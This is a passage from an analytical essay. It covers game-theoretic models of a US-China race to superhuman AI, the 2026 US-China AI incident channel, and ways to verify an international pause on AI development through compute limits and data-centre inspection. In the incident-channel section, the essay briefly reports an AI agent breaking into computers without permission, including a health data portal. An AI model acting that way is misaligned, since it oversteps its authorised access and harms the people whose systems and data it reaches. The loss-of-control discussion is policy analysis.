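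In the stag hunt, a state therefore has to be fairly sure that its rival will abstain. With these payoffs, it does better to abstain if the chance that the rival abstains is above (1 − *q*)*W*/(*qD*). That is 44 per cent when *q* is 20 per cent, but 90 per cent when *q* is 11 per cent, just past the threshold. The essay points out that the threshold for *q* doesn't depend on how bad it is to lose the race. How sure a state must be of its rival does depend on this. If losing were five times as bad as winning is good, a state facing a 20 per cent risk would have to be 71 per cent sure that its rival would abstain. This supports Aschenbrenner's point about fear, even when the risk is too high for the hope of winning to justify building.

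Ash's main argument was that AI differs from nuclear weapons. A country can build a bomb and leave it in a silo, so each side can deter the other. With AI, building and firing are the same act, and a country that has held back has nothing to retaliate with. But for the same reason, building is dangerous to the builder. The essay compares this to the fear among the physicists who made the first atomic bomb that it might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. Their calculations showed the chance was tiny. If it had been large, neither side in the war would have wanted to detonate a bomb, however much it feared the other's army.

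States also have reasons to hold back besides the risk of losing control. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, as the case for racing assumes, a rival about to lose the race has a strong reason to start a war first. The race could also undermine liberal democracy in the country that wins it. These dangers can be added to *q*. A state that put the risk of losing control at 6 per cent and the risk of an equally ruinous war at 5 per cent would be past the 10 per cent threshold.

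Some influential people already say that advanced AI could be catastrophic. According to the essay, Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of doom at 10 per cent or more, while Altman has said only that it is "not zero". China's President Xi Jinping has mentioned the risk of losing control in a speech, though the remark is hard to interpret, according to the essay. None of the three executives decides what the United States does.

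### A model with four outcomes

In the simple version, a state that abstains cannot win, but Roussel and colleagues model a competition in which a cautious state still can. Two states each choose to race or to pause. Pausing slows a state down, but its AI will be safe if it wins. A racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, which would ruin both states.

The result depends on four quantities:

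- The capability gap determines who is likely to win if both states make the same choice. Equal states each have a 50 per cent chance.
- The winner's advantage, *a*, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and losing to a rival that keeps control of its AI is worth 1 − *a*. At *a* = 1 the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI, *C*, is measured against the value of a safe win and can be greater than 1.
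- Technological uncertainty, *σ*, determines how much luck matters. When it is low, a small advantage in speed nearly decides the race.

With *σ* at 0.1, a state that races against an equal that pauses wins 82 per cent of the time. If the winner takes everything, two equal states can expect these payoffs:

| Cost of uncontrolled AI | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause while the rival races |
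|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.03 | −0.19 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 |

When the cost is 1, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. When it is 3, each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races, so its choice depends on whether it trusts the other to pause. When it is 10, each does better by pausing, whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues call the first case preemption and the last safe harmony.

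The boundaries between these outcomes follow from two formulas in the paper's appendix. Let *r* be the 15 per cent risk, and *P* the chance that the rival wins if both states make the same choice. A state will pause alongside a pausing rival if

*C* ≥ (*a*/*r*)(1 − e^(−*r*/*σ*)) *P* − 1

and it will pause even against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ ((1 − *r*)*a*/*r*)(e^(*r*/*σ*) − 1) *P* − 1

In a winner-takes-all race between equal states, a mutual pause can hold once the harm from uncontrolled AI would be more than about 1.6 times the value of winning (the first boundary). Above about 8.9 times (the second boundary), the states don't need to trust each other for the pause to hold.

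A state can prefer to pause even when its rival races, because pausing lowers the risk of catastrophe. If both race, that risk is 15 per cent. If one pauses, it still has an 18 per cent chance of winning, in which case its AI is safe, so the risk falls to about 12 per cent. When the catastrophe is bad enough, that reduction is worth more to the state than a better chance of winning.

A smaller winner's advantage makes a pause easier to sustain. If the loser of a safe race keeps 30 per cent of the prize (*a* = 0.7), the two boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A believable promise to share the benefits of AI, or not to use it for conquest, could therefore partly substitute for fear. More uncertainty has a similar effect. With *σ* doubled to 0.2, a state that races alone wins only 68 per cent of the time, and the boundaries are about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues describe *σ* as uncertainty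 about whether superhuman AI is possible at all, but in their formulas somebody always wins, so it measures how much the outcome of the race depends on chance.

The fourth outcome, subversion, arises when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. It has little need to hurry, and once *C* is above about 1.4 it pauses whatever its rival does. The rival can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing while the leader pauses, and it keeps racing until *C* reaches about 3.6. Subversion therefore occurs between those two values, where the rival cuts corners on safety while the leader pauses.

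Aschenbrenner wants the democracies to build a healthy lead so that they can use part of it for safety, for instance by delaying for six months at a critical moment. In the model, a lead makes the leader more careful, but *C* must also be higher before the other side will stop. Two equals can sustain a mutual pause once *C* reaches 1.6, although up to 8.9 either might race out of mistrust. With the large lead, a mutual pause is possible only once *C* reaches 3.6, but it then holds without trust, because the laggard knows that the leader would pause anyway.

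The 15 per cent figure draws on surveys of AI researchers. Roussel and colleagues note that median forecasts of human extinction are nearer 5 per cent, but they chose a higher figure to cover other disasters, such as a permanent loss of control. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk, a mutual pause between equal states in a winner-takes-all race could hold only once *C* reached about 2.9, rather than 1.6.

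No formula gives the value of *C*. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of it are rising. They cite a 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which over 30,000 people signed; President Biden's executive order on AI safety later that year; and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Britain's AI safety summit. This is weak evidence that the estimates are still rising in 2026. A government gives up little by signing a declaration, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to prohibit superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues concede that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited.

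### A pause that ends in building

When both states in this model pause, one of them still builds superhuman AI. A mutual pause is worth 0.50 to each of two equal states because each has an even chance at a prize of 1 and nobody is in danger. The model can therefore be used to work out when states would accept a delay for safety, but not when they would leave the technology unbuilt.

Lasting abstention would be harder to sustain than a pause. If both states had given up development, one that resumed it would face no competitor, so its chance of winning would rise from 82 to 100 per cent. Resuming would then be worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*. If both states rated the present at 0.5, halfway between winning and losing, they would keep abstaining only if *C* were above 2.3, compared with 1.6 for the pause. If they rated the present no higher than losing, *C* would have to be above 5.7.

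The model also assumes that a pause makes AI completely safe. If researchers never found a reliable way to control superhuman AI, the reward for waiting would never come, and a government that had agreed to a delay would have to decide whether to accept a permanent halt.

Disagreement about the danger is a more immediate problem. In the model, both states have the same estimate of *C*, but suppose one government puts it at 3 and the other at 0.5. The sceptical government races regardless. The worried one would pause if the other did, but because its estimate is below 8.9, it races too.

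Roussel and colleagues list further simplifications. Their states choose only once, whereas real governments would reconsider every year as AI improved. They expect that adding more states would make a mutual pause less likely. They also treat each country as a single rational actor, although an American president has to think about elections every four years, and a policy that would benefit the country in a decade may lose the governing party votes now.

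The race in the model also ends as soon as one state succeeds. In reality, the loser might go on to build its own AI, which could be unsafe even if the winner's was safe. A careful winner would then gain less security from its care, but a state tempted to join a race would know that its own AI added to the danger. In an exchange below *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, its author observes that if a loser's AI can also cause doom, then above some level of risk each side would rather abstain whatever the other does.

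### Why other models end in a race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance scholar David Tan, comes to the opposite conclusion about fear. As the comparison with firms showed, the loss from a catastrophe cancels out of every player's decision in his model. His numbers can be filled in to show how. Suppose that deploying AGI costs 1, that it is safe with a probability of 90 per cent, that the winner takes everything, and that a catastrophe costs each state 20. If AGI is worth 2, the first state to deploy expects

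0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 20 − 1 = −1.2

The other state gets none of the prize but bears the same risk, so its expected payoff is −0.1 × 20 = −2. Each state would rather lose 1.2 than 2, so each tries to deploy first.

With these numbers, a state deploys as soon as AGI is worth more than 1.1, although deployment only breaks even at 3.3. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens this region without deterring any state. If the loss were 50 instead of 20, the break-even point would rise to 6.7, but states would still deploy at 1.1.

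Fear of catastrophe can even speed up deployment. Suppose each state believes its own AI has a 95 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 90 per cent. Deploying first then cuts the expected loss from catastrophe from 2 to 1. That reduction alone covers the cost of deployment, so each state would deploy AGI however little it was worth. The more a government fears catastrophe, the more it wants to deploy before a rival it considers less careful. Tan therefore doubts that a limited disaster, a "warning shot", would slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

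All this depends on what a state expects to happen if it waits. In Tan's model, if one state doesn't deploy, its rival always does. If the model included an outcome in which neither deploys, worth 0, a state that trusted its rival to wait would compare −1.2 with 0 and wait too. In nuclear deterrence, which Tan himself uses as a comparison, a state that waits survives as long as the other side also waits, and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. Tan defends leaving out this outcome by saying that his model is about the last stage of a race already under way, when a state takes its opponent's acceleration for granted.

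His remedy is consistent with the effect of a smaller winner's advantage in Roussel and colleagues' model. In the same example, guaranteeing the loser 40 per cent of the prize would raise the value at which states deploy from 1.1 to 5.6, where deployment is worthwhile for the two states together. An equal split would remove the reason to hurry. Tan also considers making states post a deposit that they forfeit if they deploy without a safety certificate, but admits that no deposit could be large enough to match the catastrophe.

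*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, models two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. If either accelerates, both bear a shared cost. Suppose that getting AGI first is worth 100 and getting it second is worth 40, and that a country at the baseline pace has a 30 per cent chance of beating one that accelerates. If neither accelerates, each expects 70. A country that accelerates alone expects 82 minus the shared cost.

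If the shared cost is less than 12, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is more than 12, both countries keeping to the baseline is also an equilibrium. The threshold is 12 rather than the whole gap of 60 between first and second place because accelerating raises the chance of coming first by only 20 percentage points. The RAND model therefore allows for cooperation, despite the paper's title. But no shared cost is high enough to make a country hold back regardless of what its rival does. If the rival accelerates, a country gets 70 by accelerating and 58 by holding back, each minus the same shared cost, which cancels out just as it does in Tan's model.

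Abraham and colleagues also model the race over many rounds, with some income from ordinary AI in each. This can make restraint harder. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance in each round that AGI doesn't arrive, and that a country accelerating alone earns 2 more per round than it would at the baseline pace. It can expect nine such rounds, which earn it another 18. The shared cost must then be above 30, rather than 12, to deter it. If the other country would respond by accelerating too, the extra income would last only one round. Patient countries could then keep to the baseline, provided that each earned more per round when both held back than when both accelerated. The threat to respond works only if each country can tell what the other is doing.

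The models differ mainly in what they assume about a world where nobody rushes, and about who controls the risk:

| Model | If nobody rushes | What the risk depends on | When fear of catastrophe can stop a state |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* | Nobody builds | Whether anyone builds | When the rival abstains |
| Roussel and colleagues | One state builds safely | How careful the winner is | When the rival pauses, or always if the cost is high enough |
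| Abraham and colleagues | One state builds at the baseline pace | Whether either state accelerates | When the rival keeps to the baseline |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | Left out, since the rival always deploys | How long safety research has lasted | Never |

Only the first model describes a world in which superhuman AI stays unbuilt. In the RAND model, one country is certain to develop AGI, so the countries can only choose how much risk to take in developing it.

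Another RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), puts more weight on hostility. It starts with a one-off game between the United States and China in which cooperation would bring the most growth but each side sabotages the other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the competition worse, whereas repeated play can sustain restraint in Abraham and colleagues' model. Conditions for cooperation may appear only when Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

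The behaviour of real states can't easily settle which model is right. Two governments may race because each believes that winning is worth the risk, or only because each fears that the other won't stop. Their statements to each other and the agreements they make are slightly better evidence.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

When Xi visited the United States in September 2026, the two governments agreed to continue their earlier talks on AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the White House's announcement that a new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, President Trump and Xi had agreed to use "super intelligence" as the term for AI. The Chinese government's English statement still used the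 term AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which otherwise nearly match. In both, the two sides agree to exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about incidents.

The Greek technology site InfoCom, in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), noted that the White House had not said when the US-China channel for AI incidents would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share.

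In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger for a warning would be an AI agent getting into computers in the other country without permission. After the break-in at Hugging Face, Australia had already said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo pointed out that the two governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before either sends a warning.

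On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the work had begun and that the two countries were establishing the warning channel. He also expected them to share good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. In Sputnik's account, he was describing plans for cooperation rather than results of the exchange due that month.

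None of these measures limits what either country may build, which fits the positions both have taken elsewhere. VOA reports that Trump doesn't want to share America's technological lead, and the experts it interviewed didn't expect the talks to cover technological cooperation or comprehensive rules for AI. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thought the September results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. He sees the United States as ahead, but China as close enough to believe it can catch up. China's position then resembles that of the laggard in Roussel and colleagues' model, where the laggard has the most to gain by racing while the leader pauses.

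The talks could still change the calculation. A government that learns of serious accidents abroad may raise its estimate of *q*, since its own developers use similar methods. If both governments raised their estimates from 5 to 20 per cent, the prisoner's dilemma in the first example would become a stag hunt, and an agreement to stop would become possible.

But a channel of this kind also gives each government a list of the other's failures. If American and Chinese officials each concluded from it that the other country's developers were careless, both would be in the position Tan describes, where greater fear of a catastrophe is a reason to hurry. The exchange of testing methods might help more, because it could narrow the difference in safety that each side imagines. In a stag hunt, a government most needs to know whether the other has stopped building, and it would not learn this from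 either the channel or the exchange.

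## What an agreement not to build needs in order to hold

A government that has promised not to build superhuman AI needs to know whether its rival is keeping the same promise, and to know early enough to respond. Most proposals for an AI agreement are modeled on arms control. Each party declares what it owns, inspectors monitor what it has declared, intelligence services and informants look for what it has hidden, and the other parties respond if it cheats.

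Each side must be able to respond to a violation in time. Suppose a secret project needs ten months to gain a decisive lead, and the other side needs two months to restart its own project. If the other side discovers the violation after seven months, it has a month to spare. If discovery takes nine months, the response comes a month too late, however good the evidence is. Those ten months are the response window, and an agreement becomes harder to keep as the window shrinks.

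Parties would mainly declare their compute, because ideas and code are hard to count. The UN advisory brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that inspectors can measure compute, for instance in operations per second, and that only a few companies have enough of it to matter.

### An open-ended halt and a planned delay

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes a full draft treaty. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to halt progress towards superintelligence until people can build it safely, which they think could take decades. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition, and countries that didn't join would face sanctions and a ban on buying AI chips.

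Their draft would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale.

To enforce these limits, the coalition would locate AI chips and keep any group of them more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cheater who stayed within the chip limit and ran the chips at half their top speed would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

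A party that suspected another could request a surprise inspection, and the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. The coalition's Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own sites. A veto would look suspicious, and each government would also have satellites, spies and reports from whistleblowers, whom the parties would promise to protect. Still, the veto is a serious weakness, because those two countries are the most able to build superhuman AI in secret.

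The response to a violation would start with a request for an explanation and go on to sanctions. As a last resort, the draft allows what it calls protective actions, such as sabotaging or bombing data centres. Parties would agree in advance not to treat such an attack as aggression. That promise might hold if the target were a small country, but it is hard to imagine either nuclear superpower keeping it after an attack on its own territory.

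The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit group of forecasters, published a different proposal, called Plan A, in July 2026. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down until the world is ready. The group's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A through a story in which superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

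Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author wrote some of the plan's text but speaks only for himself, describes how the plan would work. The two countries would take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both can audit. They would then set a ceiling on AI capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they would pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts, and put large numbers of those systems to work on making superintelligence safe.

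| | Scher and colleagues' draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| **What stops** | Large training runs and research that leads towards superintelligence | Development above a ceiling that both countries raise together |
| **What continues** | Use of existing models, small training runs and specialised AI | Development up to the level of the best human experts |
| **How long it lasts** | No end date, with a review every three years | A pause from about 2035 to 2040 |
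| **What happens when a country leaves** | It gives 12 months' notice and surrenders or disables its large chip clusters | Its rival may be able to switch off its data centres |

Under the draft treaty, a country that withdrew would still be a legitimate target for protective actions if it started to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that such terms are hard to enforce, and suggest that nervous parties could also install switches in each other's chip clusters that could permanently shut the clusters down. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, lists switches of this kind among the safeguards in case Plan A breaks down.

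The two designs differ on whether a long pause is safer than a short one. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, because nobody knows how hard it is to make superintelligence safe. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's forecasters think a complete and permanent pause would almost certainly fall apart within a few years or decades, perhaps at a worse moment for international relations. They also think a longer pause would give a cheat more time to succeed. However, Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who summarise the same interview, report that the pause could continue past its end date indefinitely if the safety problem remained unsolved.

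Scher and colleagues say the agreement should last as long as necessary, but that keeping it in place that long may not be practical. They say leaders may one day have to weigh the risk of a secret project against the risk of dropping the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

Plan A would do little to keep people from becoming dispensable. In its scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. Governments pay everyone a dividend, so the one-sided dependence on the state that Kulveit and colleagues warn about would begin years before superintelligence. The draft treaty would preserve more human work because it freezes capabilities near their current level, though employers could still replace people with existing models.

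Another criticism, made in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, is that Plan A contains only half of a deal. The plan explains in detail how governments would make all use of compute visible to each other, but gives no procedure for deciding what to allow. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues provides one, but it gives both superpowers a veto. A veto works better for a halt than for a delay, because the treaty's limits would stay as they were if the two governments couldn't agree. Under Plan A, they would have to agree again each time they raised the ceiling.

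### Inspecting a rival's data centre

Inspectors have to distinguish a data centre that answers customers' questions from one that trains a forbidden model. They could do this by reading everything that passes through the data centre, but they would also see customers' data, trade secrets and possibly military work. Even a list of data centre locations would help an enemy choose targets. The political scientists Coe and Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare because the transparency that proves a country is complying can also threaten its security.

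Engineers have tried to design inspections that reveal much less. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a tap on every cable that carries information into or out of a data centre. Each tap computes a "hash" of the data, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. Anyone who has the data can compute the same string, but nobody can reconstruct the data from it. Changing the data even slightly would produce a different string.

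*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* explains that the inspected country keeps the data and gives the inspecting country only the fingerprints. Later, the inspectors pick some fingerprints at random and ask for the data behind them. The inspected country can't substitute innocent data, because the fingerprints wouldn't match. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the check takes place on computers with no outside connection, so the inspectors learn whether the records are in order without taking them away.

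Random checks can detect forbidden training even if inspectors look at only a small share of a data centre's records. Suppose 1 per cent of the records come from forbidden training. If inspectors check 500 records at random, the chance that they miss all the forbidden ones is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 per cent.

This answers the part of Coe and Vaynman's objection that concerns a data centre's contents. It doesn't conceal the data centre's location or size, so a government that wants to keep a military facility secret would still have to reveal it or break the agreement.

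Taps also don't help with data centres that inspectors don't know about. Plan A's forecasters estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips from sales records, electricity use and other evidence. If the world had the equivalent of 10 million H100s, the remaining 1.5 per cent would be 150,000. Connected and running at half speed, these could complete a training run of 10²⁴ operations in under four hours. The forecasters still think a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, because its rivals would have so much more compute. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain substantially uncertain.

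Much of the equipment doesn't exist yet. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford's AI governance initiative, concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, even on pessimistic assumptions. It predicts that some agreements would work with existing hardware and others would require major investment. Astral Codex Ten gives a more optimistic estimate of one or two years to develop the technology for Plan A.

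The engineers sound more cautious. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya lists open problems, including whether a tap can split an optical signal without weakening it too much and whether factories could make enough taps in time. He recommends starting with a demonstration in a data centre that runs only finished models. *If you can't trust then verify*, an introduction that he reviewed, repeats his warning that many pieces still need extensive work. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes tools under construction and asks governments and companies which claims they most want to check. Their answer matters because some tools can check only one kind of claim.

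If governments agreed to a halt before the taps were ready, they would have to rely on human inspectors. Scher and colleagues propose giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips at first. That is feasible with today's technology, but it leaves in place much of the security problem that the taps would solve.

### How much monitoring is enough

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), a working paper by the economist Li Gan, calculates how good monitoring has to be for two rivals to keep an agreement, and how that requirement changes over time. Its numbers are illustrative, and Gan has no evidence for some of them, so the paper's dates are not forecasts of how long a treaty would last.

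Two countries agree to pause AI development for 36 months while continuing their safety research. One of them, the follower, starts six months behind the leader. Each can keep the agreement or secretly advance, with these payoffs:

| A country's own choice | Rival pauses | Rival advances |
|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| **Advance** | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Gan derives these numbers from a few assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over advanced AI is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one breaks out successfully and takes it all. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, while a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 to the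 country that breaks out.

Without monitoring, countries face a prisoner's dilemma. With monitoring, a country may discover another's breakout in time to restart its own programme. It will then do so, because racing is worth 1.0 to it and waiting only 0.6. The cheat also gets 1.0 in that case, instead of the 3.2 it would get if it were not discovered in time. If the chance of discovery in time is *p*, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*p* on average, compared with 2.5 for complying. A country therefore does better to comply if *p* is more than 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent.

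How much monitoring this takes depends on the time available. Suppose that monitoring of intensity *m* would discover an ongoing breakout *m* times a month on average, at random moments. The chance that it discovers nothing during a response window of *w* months is then e^(−*mw*), so deterrence requires

*m* ≥ ln(2.2/1.5)/*w* = 0.383/*w*

With a window of 12 months, *m* has to be at least 0.032, which means a discovery has to take no more than about 31 months on average.

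The countries also have to be willing to pay for monitoring, which costs each of them 27*m*. A mutual pause is worth 1.5 more to each than a race, so neither will spend more than 1.5, and *m* can't exceed 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Monitoring can deter a breakout without costing more than the agreement is worth only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months.

This result offers limited comfort. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. Even if both countries spent as much as they were willing to, a breakout in a 12-month window would still succeed about half the time. To reduce that to 10 per cent, each country would have to spend about 5.2, twice what the pause is worth. The agreement holds because cheating is a poor bet for a government that calculates as Gan assumes, and it could fail if one government miscalculated or valued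 victory much more highly.

Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium, however good the monitoring is. If a country expects its rival to cheat, complying brings it between 0.6 and 1.0, depending on whether it detects the cheating in time, while advancing brings it 1.0. Monitoring makes cooperation possible, but each government must also expect the other to cooperate.

### The shrinking window

The follower in Gan's example is six months behind the leader but would need 12 months to catch up if the leader stopped. At first, 81 per cent of the follower's progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it gains less from these as it catches up.

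During the pause neither country's AI improves, so the gap between them stays the same, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that research speeds up with the square root of compute, so each country's capacity for research doubles every year. A secret project that starts later in the pause therefore has the same gap to close but more compute, so it catches up sooner.

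| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time, in months | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Value of complying, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The value of a race stays at 1.0 throughout. At month 18.9, the catch-up time falls to the critical value of 6.89 months, and from then on neither country would voluntarily pay for enough monitoring. The agreement then fails, even though both countries have kept it and neither has gained on the other.

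How long cooperation can last depends heavily on the cost of monitoring. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last until month 31.8, when too little of the 36-month pause remains for a breakout to succeed before the scheduled restart. If it costs twice as much, the agreement can't begin. Slow responses also matter: if the leader needs two months to restart its programme, cooperation can last only until month 10.9, instead of month 18.9.

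An agreement between closer rivals needs more monitoring. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, even if it started six months behind. Scher and colleagues suggest that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If that is right, then under Gan's payoffs an agreement couldn't begin at his baseline cost of monitoring, though it could at half that cost.

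A promise to do the same amount of safety research can extend the agreement, if inspectors verify it too. The research makes the pause safer and so more valuable, which makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worth paying for. In Gan's example, this moves the date to month 25.5.

Great fear of a race, on the other hand, can weaken an agreement. In the AI Futures Project scenario that Gan uses, a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If governments shared that estimate, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather wait than start a race, so the follower would have no retaliation to fear. The threat of a race becomes credible only after about six months of joint safety research, and the agreement then holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Greater fear makes abstaining more attractive, as in the simpler games between states, but here it also makes punishment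 less credible because the punishment is itself a race.

These dates depend most on the assumption that a country loses its position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day does overtake the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still reaches the most advanced level first. The breakout is therefore decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead, for example to attack or to extract concessions. The model also treats each review of the agreement as a separate decision. Governments that expected to renew the agreement many times might have more reason to comply.

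Plan A's five-year pause is much longer than 18.9 months. That figure doesn't apply directly to Plan A, because the countries in Gan's model pause when AI can automate the programming behind machine learning, while Plan A's countries pause when AI reaches the level of the best human experts. But unless monitoring became cheaper or the benefits of cooperation grew, a five-year pause would face the same problem, and announcing a longer one wouldn't help. In a version of the model with slower AI progress and a 72-month pause, the agreement still holds only until month 19.1.

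### Better algorithms

Gan's clock includes only the growth in chips. Better algorithms also weaken any fixed limit on compute, including Aguirre's caps. Scher and colleagues estimate from past trends that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it falls by a factor of nine in two years and 243 in five.

At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which is below the level at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty requires monitoring. The 16 chips that anyone may own without supervision would complete that training in about six days instead of four years. To keep the original protection, the coalition would have to lower its limit from 16 chips to about a fifteenth of a chip, which would mean monitoring ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone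 could do this and consider it clearly undesirable.

The compute needed for a given level of AI performance falls at an uncertain rate, and small differences in that rate compound. Aguirre cites a finding that it falls by a factor of 2.5 a year for image recognition, which amounts to a factor of about 98 over five years. Scher and colleagues rely on Ho and colleagues (2024), who estimated that it halves about every eight months for language models, with a margin of error from five to 14 months. Over five years, that range gives a reduction by a factor of about 20 to about 4,000.

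All of these figures measure how quickly the compute needed for known capabilities falls. Nobody knows how much compute superhuman AI would need to begin with, so a 243-fold fall might put it well within a small group's reach or still leave it far beyond that.

Algorithmic progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, or nearly two years' progress at the average rate. Governments could lower their limits on a schedule if algorithms improved by a factor of exactly three each year, but a sudden advance might leave the limits far too high before anyone outside the laboratory knew. A different way of making AI could need so little compute that limits on chips would hardly matter.

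### Limits on chips and research

An agreement could slow the growth of compute, the improvement of algorithms, or both. The table shows how much more training a country could do after five years if it resumed development with all its chips. It uses Gan's assumption that compute doubles every six months, and also assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year.

| | Research continues | Research stops |
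|---|---|---|
| **Chips keep accumulating** | About 250,000 times | About 1,000 times |
| **The stock of chips stays fixed** | 243 times | No increase |

Freezing the stock of chips would keep Gan's response window from shrinking, since it shrinks only because compute grows. Dismantling chips and the factories that make them would go further. Scher and colleagues think a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for a breakout, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. They chose not to require dismantling because people would lose the use of safe existing models. Plan A allows rapid growth in compute for the sake of the economic growth that comes with it, and relies on joint audits to track the new chips.

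With a fixed stock of chips, a ban on research would have to be very effective to keep the situation stable. If it cut the pace of algorithmic progress in half, the compute needed to train a model of a given capability would still fall by a factor of about 16 in five years.

Scher and colleagues would ban research that advances general AI and restrict medium-sized training runs to methods on an approved list. They believe a ban is enforceable because few people can do such research. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, and would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. They say research bans are normally a bad idea, and expect this one to be fairly broad within AI even if it has little effect in other fields.

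The number of human researchers matters less as AI systems do more of the research. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a halt should come before anyone trains a system that can substantially automate AI development, because after that governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. Anthropic already judges that its models lead part of its research, so an agreement signed now might need inspectors to check what a company's AI systems are working on, which is more intrusive than counting its chips.

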